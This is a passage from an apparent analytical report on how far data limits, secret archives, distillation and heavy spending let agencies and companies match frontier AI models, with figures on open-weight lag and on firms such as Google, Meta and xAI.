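Chai and Xiong disagree with part of this. In their measurements, repeats hold their value better when a model has more training tokens per parameter. They suspect that the opposite result comes from inferring the value of a repeat from a fitted formula, which magnifies small errors. None of these experiments used a model anywhere near frontier size, so the question is still open at the sizes that would matter to a state or a large firm.

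Data savings keep growing, and in later experiments with 100 million tokens the combined saving was almost thirteenfold. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues for a different kind of model, which learns to restore text with random parts hidden and gains more from repeated data. But even with a thirteenfold saving, a model that would otherwise need 15 trillion tokens would still need more than a trillion.

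### Learning from as much text as a child

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train the best model on the amount of language a child might encounter. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 edition, which has one track limited to 100 million words and another limited to 10 million. A 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times that amount. Entrants may go through their text ten times, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit computing power.

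The results so far are modest. The best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), trained on 100 million words under the 2026 rules, averaged 53.7% on six tests where guessing would score 42.9%. It did well on grammar, picking the correct sentence from a pair 78% of the time, but scored only 55% on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would score 50%. Models apparently learn much about how a language works from a small amount of text, but very little about the world. The entrants are mostly academics with modest hardware, so a rich agency could probably do better, but it would start far behind commercial models.

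### Making more text

A developer can also have a model write additional training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started from 200 million tokens of web text and had a model rewrite each document up to 32 times. Training on the originals and rewrites together worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text. This figure rose to 1.80 times when the model instead inserted explanations between the parts of each document, turning a short document into a very long one.

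Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote all this, so the benefit may partly reflect what Llama had learned from its own enormous training set. The team acknowledges this and gives reasons to think the method would work without an outside model, but a generator trained on 200 million tokens would have been too weak to follow the instructions. This is distillation, so an agency that uses Llama this way is not working from limited data.

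The benefit may fade in larger models too. Qin and colleagues found that paraphrasing helps small models trained on little text, but their formula predicts that it stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. Their paraphrases came from a weaker model, so paraphrases from a better model might change that.

Adding computer code is a cheaper way to extend a small collection of training text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

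### Why a thousand examples can be enough

Some of the best-known results with small datasets come from post-training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked solutions. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The original model had solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The fine-tuned model solved 17, with the help of a technique that made it produce longer reasoning before answering.

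In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got almost the same score from 817 examples. They argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and that the examples mainly showed it how to apply that mathematics at length.

That explanation fits the scale of the pre-training. Alibaba had pre-trained the model on up to 18 trillion tokens, using several hundred thousand times as much computing power as the 26-minute run. A thousand worked solutions could not have taught an untrained model to read the questions. In *s1*, the solutions came from Google's Gemini, so the small dataset also depended on a second large model.

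Kim and colleagues found something similar with a larger set of examples when they continued pre-training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on the same 4 billion tokens several times averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. The original model scored 24.3%. A few billion tokens on one subject can therefore be very valuable to an organisation that starts with a capable model.

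### Learning without human examples

A few systems have become better than any person at a task without studying human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, 2018).

AlphaZero began with random moves and played against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and used its neural network to judge which were promising. After each game, the training software adjusted the network to better predict the winner from each position and to prefer the moves that the search had favoured. The improved network then guided the search in the next games. For chess, 5,000 specialised chips generated 44 million games in nine hours.

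Computing power replaced data here because a program given the rules can work out the position after any move and determine without error who has won. Each game therefore gave AlphaZero new and correct information.

Mathematics and programming come close to this. Software can compare an answer with the known solution, check a formal proof or run a program against tests. DeepSeek used such checks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to train a model called R1-Zero without any human examples of reasoning. Its score on the same AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. But R1-Zero started as the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, so practice with automatic checks improved a model that could already interpret the questions.

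Some military and intelligence tasks suit this kind of training. A program can test whether an attack on a computer system worked, and a flight simulator can show which aircraft won. An agency with the best simulator could use it to build a better narrow system. Political assessments are different because no simulator shows what a foreign government will do, and the right answer may take years to emerge or never become known. A model trained on an inaccurate war game would get better at the game, but not necessarily at handling a real conflict.

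### What private data adds

An organisation with a large private archive can combine it with the same public web pages that everyone else can download. The archive's value therefore depends on what it adds to the public text.

In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial information company, built a language model with 50 billion parameters. *BloombergGPT*, by Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, reports that the model was trained on text from a collection of more than 700 billion tokens, about half of them financial. Most of the financial text came from the web, and Bloomberg's own writing made up less than 1% of the whole collection. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

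GPT-4 had come out two weeks before. Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with BloombergGPT later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*. On a test with series of questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial contracts, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57.

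The comparison does not isolate the value of private data, because GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much computing to train. But an agency that built its own small model would face a similar gap in computing power. Bloomberg had decades of specialised material and skilled staff, and a general model still beat its model at most of the financial tasks. Both models are long out of date, and a company in Bloomberg's position today could start from a strong open-weight model and train it further on its archive.

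### Secret archives

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a reliable count of how much text they hold, so the figures here are only illustrative. A hundred million finished reports of 1,000 words each would come to about 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Intercepted communications could be far larger. People speak about 9,000 words an hour, so transcripts of 1.25 billion hours of telephone calls would match Llama 3's total. An agency that recorded the calls of a whole country could have that much.

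Telephone calls would make a poor substitute for the web, though. They contain many greetings and arrangements, but very little organic chemistry or working computer code. Reports written to a fixed template have a related weakness, since Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses its value faster when a model trains on it repeatedly. The archive would be most useful for subjects that the public web hardly covers, such as the habits of a particular foreign military unit.

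These are also the subjects that an agency most wants to keep from its own staff. Agencies divide their secrets into *compartments*, and employees see only those they need for their work. A model trained on all the compartments doesn't keep them separate, because what it learns is spread across its parameters. A user who asks the right question might get it to reveal information they aren't cleared to see.

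In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read reports from covert sources about Chinese military technology. If a model had trained on those reports, the analyst could ask it for the sources' real names. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much," but a model given less data cannot do its job.

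The methods that get more out of limited data also make models more likely to repeat that data word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that models reproduce more of their training text verbatim when they are larger and when the text appears more often in the training data. An agency that trained a large model on many passes over a small secret archive would meet both conditions.

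An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but each model would then have less secret text to learn from. It could instead train one model on everything and restrict it to the few people cleared for all of it, but most analysts then couldn't use it. Agencies considering training on classified data, including the Pentagon, have to choose among such compromises.

The usual way around this problem is to keep the secrets out of the model. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the documents stay in a separate, searchable library. When the analyst on Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches only the library she is allowed to use and passes the relevant reports to a commercial model on a secure server. The model reads them and writes the answer, and many such systems then delete the exchange. No public chatbot could give her this answer,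 because it wouldn't have the reports, but the model she uses is no more capable than the one its developer sells.

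## How long do rivals take to match a released model?

An agency that doesn't want to depend on a commercial model can try to get an equally good one of its own. Companies, students and volunteers have been copying leading language models since 2019, some within months. The time they took depended largely on the model's size and when they decided to start.

### Copying GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the model because it was worried about misuse, and offered researchers a much smaller version instead (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It later released larger versions in stages.

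About six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full-size model. Neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model. OpenAI had not published its training text, so they recreated it by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes. On most test texts, their model predicted words about as well as GPT-2 did, as measured by perplexity. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing power.

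OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. By then, OpenAI noted, other developers had released larger models. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. A text dataset created by Brown University graduate students also made later developers' work easier. Brown's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023.

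GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and much harder to copy. OpenAI published its paper on the model in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced who built similar models and when. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not describe it publicly for another year. Meta was the first to share an equally good model with outside researchers, 23 months after the paper. Its model, OPT-175B, was also the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately. EleutherAI had tried as well, but its largest model had only 20 billion parameters.

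Cottier found that a shortage of computing power held the followers back most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. Text was comparatively cheap to collect, and most of the important ideas were public. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped the followers most, followed by donated computing power and free software for large training runs. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but had lacked the insight that such a large model would be so useful. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months (range one to eighteen) to develop a model as good as GPT-3 or discover the principles behind it.

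By 2022, building a model like GPT-3 had become much cheaper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments, while Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B with less than half as many people in the core team. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. The Meta project took only about 78 days from its start to a trained model, so most of the 23-month lag passed before Meta began.

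Cottier also estimated how far money could replace skill in copying GPT-3 when the model was two years old. With $10 million for computing, a developer could have done it with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. With only $2 million, a developer would have had very little room for failed runs, and perhaps three to seven laboratories in the world had the staff and hardware to manage it.

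Cottier was 85% confident that no state laboratory, university or very small company had built a publicly known model of this kind on its own in those two years. State institutes had been involved in some of these models, but always with a company. His list would not include any secret models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so an agency or other organisation that did no training would be roughly as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model.

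Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag the frontier using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, which it reported as about three months. Its average for January to May 2026 was four months. The increase is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the method had changed and the margin of error on the earlier figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

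Individual cases have varied more than these averages suggest. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In the summer of 2024, however, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

To calculate the 2026 figure, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day, then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that model. The lag is the time between those two dates. It grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

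On 20 April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5's score but lower than the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. By these scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

But each score is uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculated all the scores many times, each time with a different random selection of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations, which means a model that is probably still a little behind can count as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

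The choice of rule also explains why the lag in months looks too short for the lag in points. Over the same period the average gap was 8 points. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, so 8 points should correspond to

8 / 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months.

The 8 points come from the scores with no allowance for error, so they agree with the stricter result of six months. Four months is better understood as the low end of what the data allow.

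### Why other tests give different answers

Epoch AI warns that its figures may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the developers cannot see. A 2026 forum analysis measured this difference using 17 benchmarks. For each one, the writers set a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each level. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

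The likely reason is that some developers train their models on public test questions or very similar tasks. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can set the models up badly and lower their scores. OpenAI also had access to questions from one private benchmark, which could have made closed models look better than they were.

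The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model at attacking and defending computer systems, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. It did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on long exercises in simulated networks. That made the lag four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

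A model can be half a year behind and still be good enough for serious intelligence work. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An agency that wanted this ability could download GLM-5.3 and wouldn't need a secret frontier model.

The research firm SemiAnalysis compared individual models in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). It divides the history of language models into three eras and tests each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. The table lists the cases it describes. I calculated the times in the first two rows from the release dates.

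| Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | more than 16 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | about 7.5 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, updated version (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |

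Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to match each era's first closed model has halved with each new era. This conclusion depends heavily on which models they count as first. They start the latest era with Claude Opus 4.5, even though GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests and took longer to match. DeepSeek-V3 had also roughly matched GPT-4o in 7.5 months, back in the first era. The table suggests that catching up has become faster, but not that the time keeps halving.

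Others see no such trend. The forum analysis found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks it has stayed at about six months, and in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) he expects it to be six to nine months in future. The direction is disputed, but nearly all recent estimates are between four and ten months.

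### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek's pursuit of OpenAI's o1 shows how much the time taken to match a model can depend on what counts as matching it. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used *reasoning model*, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, and on several benchmarks it reached levels that only the o1 preview had reached before. R1's release shook stock markets in January 2025.

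On the broader set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, R1 was still 12 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap in May with an updated version, a lag of 8.5 months. The result is similar on Epoch AI's index, where the May version scored 139.6 and the full o1, from December 2024, scored 140.6.

DeepSeek also seems to have done it with much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at perhaps 4 × 10²⁵, though the o1 figure is little more than a guess.

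A newcomer would need longer than four or 8.5 months to match a released model. DeepSeek already had a cluster, an experienced team and a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3, when it trained R1. An agency that decided to respond to o1 in September 2024 without any of these would have started much further behind. In most of the other recent cases too, the companies that caught up were already training models when the leader released the one they matched.

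### Why a fixed target gets cheaper

Later developers can buy better chips, as Meta did for OPT-175B. They also have better algorithms and better training data, so they need less arithmetic to get the same result. Suppose the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls to a third of its previous level every year. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so two years later a developer would need

2.1 × 10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

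If the requirement fell sixfold a year, it would drop to 5.8 × 10²³ after two years. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. The table starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and assumes both rates stay constant.

| Years after GPT-4 | To match GPT-4, falling 3× a year | To match GPT-4, falling 6× a year | Largest run, growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
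| 1 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 7.8 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, even at the slower rate, matching GPT-4 takes about 680 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $3.2 million, compared with $29 million for the original amount of compute. By then, the largest training run uses 225 times as much compute as is needed to match GPT-4.

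Real models give some idea of the true rate. By June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4, Alibaba had trained Qwen2-72B to almost the same ECI score with about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sevenfold saving, or nearly fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B came out a month later with a similar score but used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a saving of only about twofold a year. So a follower's savings depend heavily on how good its own methods are. Part of the apparent saving may come from training on benchmark-like questions or on text generated by stronger models.

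The cost of running a model also falls. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### What followers learn from leaders

Cheaper chips and better algorithms are available to everyone, including the leader. Other advantages mainly help whoever is behind.

One reason rivals can catch up quickly is that they know the approach works. Before o1, a laboratory that wanted to train a reasoning model had to risk a lot of computing power on an idea that might fail. Within months of o1's release, several laboratories had produced reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. Something similar happened in biology after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics got close to reproducing it within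 seven months, although DeepMind had made only limited information public by then.

Followers can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and use free software that others have already debugged. Lambert describes a culture in Silicon Valley in which researchers chat with friends about the latest technical secrets of their models. Chinese laboratories share ideas more formally and build on each other's published work. A defence agency could read the same papers, but its researchers couldn't swap secrets with friends at other laboratories, and strict secrecy would make it harder to recruit people who want to publish.

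The quickest way to catch up is still to start from an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. A government project that did so would inherit the original developer's choices, including what text to train on, which the project might not be able to check.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A closed model's parameters stay on the developer's servers, but customers can see its answers. A rival can use those answers as worked examples to train its own model, a method called distillation. Getting such examples from human experts would be expensive.

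*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports an early attempt to imitate ChatGPT by training open models with up to 13 billion parameters on its answers. Human raters at first thought the imitations were about as good as the original, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's style without most of its knowledge. More targeted tests showed that they had hardly closed the gap in ability, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

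Distillation works better when the student model is already strong and the teacher writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from R1. The table gives three of the results Epoch AI lists. AIME tests mathematics, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
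| Qwen student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher in mathematics but was further behind in science, where factual knowledge matters more. The smallest learned far less from the same teacher. This fits the 2023 finding that copied answers are a poor substitute for a capable base model.

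Distilling a model takes little text compared with pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, of which MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. Google has made a similar complaint. Fast Company Middle East reports that somebody allegedly sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn why it works so well.

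These accusations come from competitors, and a company that sells an expensive model has an interest in attributing a cheaper rival's success to copying. Even if every accusation is true, copying may not explain most of that success. Lambert thinks constant distillation is probably a large part of how open-weight models keep up, but he expects it to matter less over time. Developers now do more of their post-training with reinforcement learning, and a follower has to build the practice tasks and run that training itself.

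Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a developer reach broad, near-frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin and comes partly from OpenAI's small models, which OpenAI probably distils from its large ones. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the small model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall.

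### Why catching up rarely leads to overtaking

All of the lags above measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap is a forecast and depends on how fast the follower improves.

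If a follower is 8 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index and both improve by 15 points a year, the follower will reach the leader's present level in a little over six months but will still be 8 points behind. To draw level within a year, it would have to gain 23 points while the leader gains 15, which means improving about one and a half times as fast.

As a follower catches up, it loses most of the advantages of following and has to pay for its own failed experiments. Even if it learned a rival's complete recipe on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version, during which the frontier would rise almost 4 points at the present rate.

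Epoch AI considered whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compensate with cleverer methods. A small budget forces a team to be economical, and the team may be more willing to try risky ideas because a failed run costs less. But the leaders can run more experiments, pay higher salaries and adopt any method that a smaller rival publishes. Some methods also save more at larger scale. If both sides use the same improvement, the tenfold difference in computing power remains. Epoch AI concludes that the smaller developers probably can't make up the whole difference, though a breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change that.

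However, in one recent result, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for 2026. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it and partly because developers can train for public benchmarks. So a follower can lead on a particular set of tests before people who use both models consider it better.

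Unlike a small laboratory, a rich government could in principle buy as much computing power as the leaders have, which would remove the tenfold handicap. It would still have to find improvements that the leaders had not found, and do so faster than they did.

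## Which large firms have caught up by spending, and which have not?

Some of the world's richest companies have been trying to match the leading models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all reached the leading group, though not all stayed there. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi came close. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft have relied on other companies for the best models in their products.

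The table compares the seven companies. Its last column uses the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates by combining nine benchmarks into one score. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced several of the tests in October, which changed the scale, so scores can be compared only within one version of the index.

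| Company | Start of the effort | Money or chips | First competitive model | Time taken | Index, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2022, after ChatGPT | Its own AI chips | Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 14 months | 60 |
| xAI | March 2023, when Musk founded it | 100,000 H100s by September 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | 35 |
| Meta | Summer 2025, new laboratory | Up to $145 billion in 2026 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | About 9 months | 50 |
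| Xiaomi | 2023, first language-model team | No reliable figure | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, by June 2026 | About 3 years | Behind the open-weight leaders (32) |
| Amazon | 2023, first Titan models | $8 billion invested in Anthropic | None so far | – | Outside the top six |
| Microsoft | March 2024, new AI division | 15,000 H100s for its first large model | None so far | – | Outside the top six |
| Apple | June 2024, new assistant announced | About $13 billion of capital spending in 2025 | None so far | – | Outside the top six |

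How long each company took depended heavily on where it started. Meta had been training large language models for years before the summer of 2025, so its nine months were the time it took to recover after falling behind. xAI started with money and a dozen experienced founders, so its 23 months are a better guide to how long a newcomer would take.

### Google after ChatGPT

No later challenger has started from as strong a position as Google had in 2022. Its researchers had invented the *transformer*, the network design behind all of these models, and it had capable unreleased language models. It still didn't release a rival to GPT-4 until February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4 came out. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 with an advertisement in which Bard made a mistake about a space telescope, and the parent company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. In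 April Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December the merged laboratory announced the GPT-4 rival, Gemini Ultra.

When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it claimed a record 90.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. But the models were tested differently. Gemini generated 32 reasoned answers to each question, while GPT-4 answered once after seeing five examples. Google's technical report also compared the models under the same conditions. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with the first method and trailed by 83.7% to 86.4% with the second. These results suggest that the two models were roughly level on MMLU.

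Google took another year to get ahead. In Epoch AI's table of record ECI scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place at the end of March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's release. It scored 144.6, compared with 142.7 for the previous leader, OpenAI's o1. The margins of error overlap, so the lead was uncertain. OpenAI's o3 passed it sixteen days later with 147.1.

Since then Google has lost and regained the lead several times. In early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro entered the Intelligence Index in first place, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A few months later, according to FutureSearch, Google's best models were about 15 points behind the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI and had dropped out of the top 15. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini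 4 Carbon then returned Google to first place by one point. Within about three weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had both overtaken it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta had plenty of chips and an experienced team, and in July 2024 its best model matched the best closed model. Nine months later it released Llama 4. The launch announcement raised expectations, but the model disappointed nearly everyone who tried it.

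The announcement, which Willison reproduces, claimed that one of the new models, Maverick, beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a wide range of benchmarks. It also gave an "experimental chat version" of Maverick a rating of 1,417 on LMArena. On this website, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A model that leads another by d points should win a fraction

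P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

The rating put Maverick second on the site, but voters had judged a different version from the one Meta released for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the customised model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena then ranked the ordinary version, which came around 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that this was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

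Meta had a partial defence. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta said it experiments with many versions of its models. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks to get better results.

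A developer can therefore move a model about thirty places up a ranking by tuning it for the judges, without making it better at much else. Nobody outside Meta would have discovered this if the company had published the rating without releasing the model.

### Meta's second attempt

Meta responded to Llama 4 by spending much more. It paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August 2025 Meta had hired at least 18 researchers from OpenAI and others from Google. Hindustan Times' *Meet TBD Lab, Meta’s Superintelligence SWAT Team* reports that Meta made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and at least two worth $1 billion over several years.

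The first result was Muse Spark in April 2026. It scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta had released no new model in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. It never released Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had previewed as its most powerful model yet.

In October 2026 Meta followed Muse Spark with Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says the company began rebuilding its foundations fourteen months earlier and is now "pushing the frontier". Meta trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, enough power for roughly 700,000 H100s. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* reports that Meta expects to spend up to $145 billion for the year.

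At launch, the independent scores largely supported Meta. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Artificial Analysis then introduced the new version of its index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. The table shows the same models' scores before and after the change.

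| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 49 |

Muse Wonder Full went from three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to seven behind when Artificial Analysis revised its index. This may be because Meta had prepared its model for the public tests, but the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon fell too. Artificial Analysis also dropped a test of office work on which Muse Wonder Full had been almost level with Claude Opus 5.5, and the new version gives a quarter of the weight to science, where OpenAI's models are strong.

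Voters rank the models differently again. In late November, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Muse Wonder fourth on Arena (formerly LMArena), behind three Google models. Claude Fable 5.2, which was first on the Intelligence Index, came seventh. Meta is in the leading group on all of these measures but hasn't led on any of them.

### xAI and the building of Colossus

xAI trained its early Grok models on rented machines. For Grok 3 it built its own cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that 100,000 H100s were online and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reports. Lockwood cites the same figure from Nvidia, along with a more striking one: training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. Nvidia sold xAI the chips and helped to build the cluster, so it is not a neutral witness.

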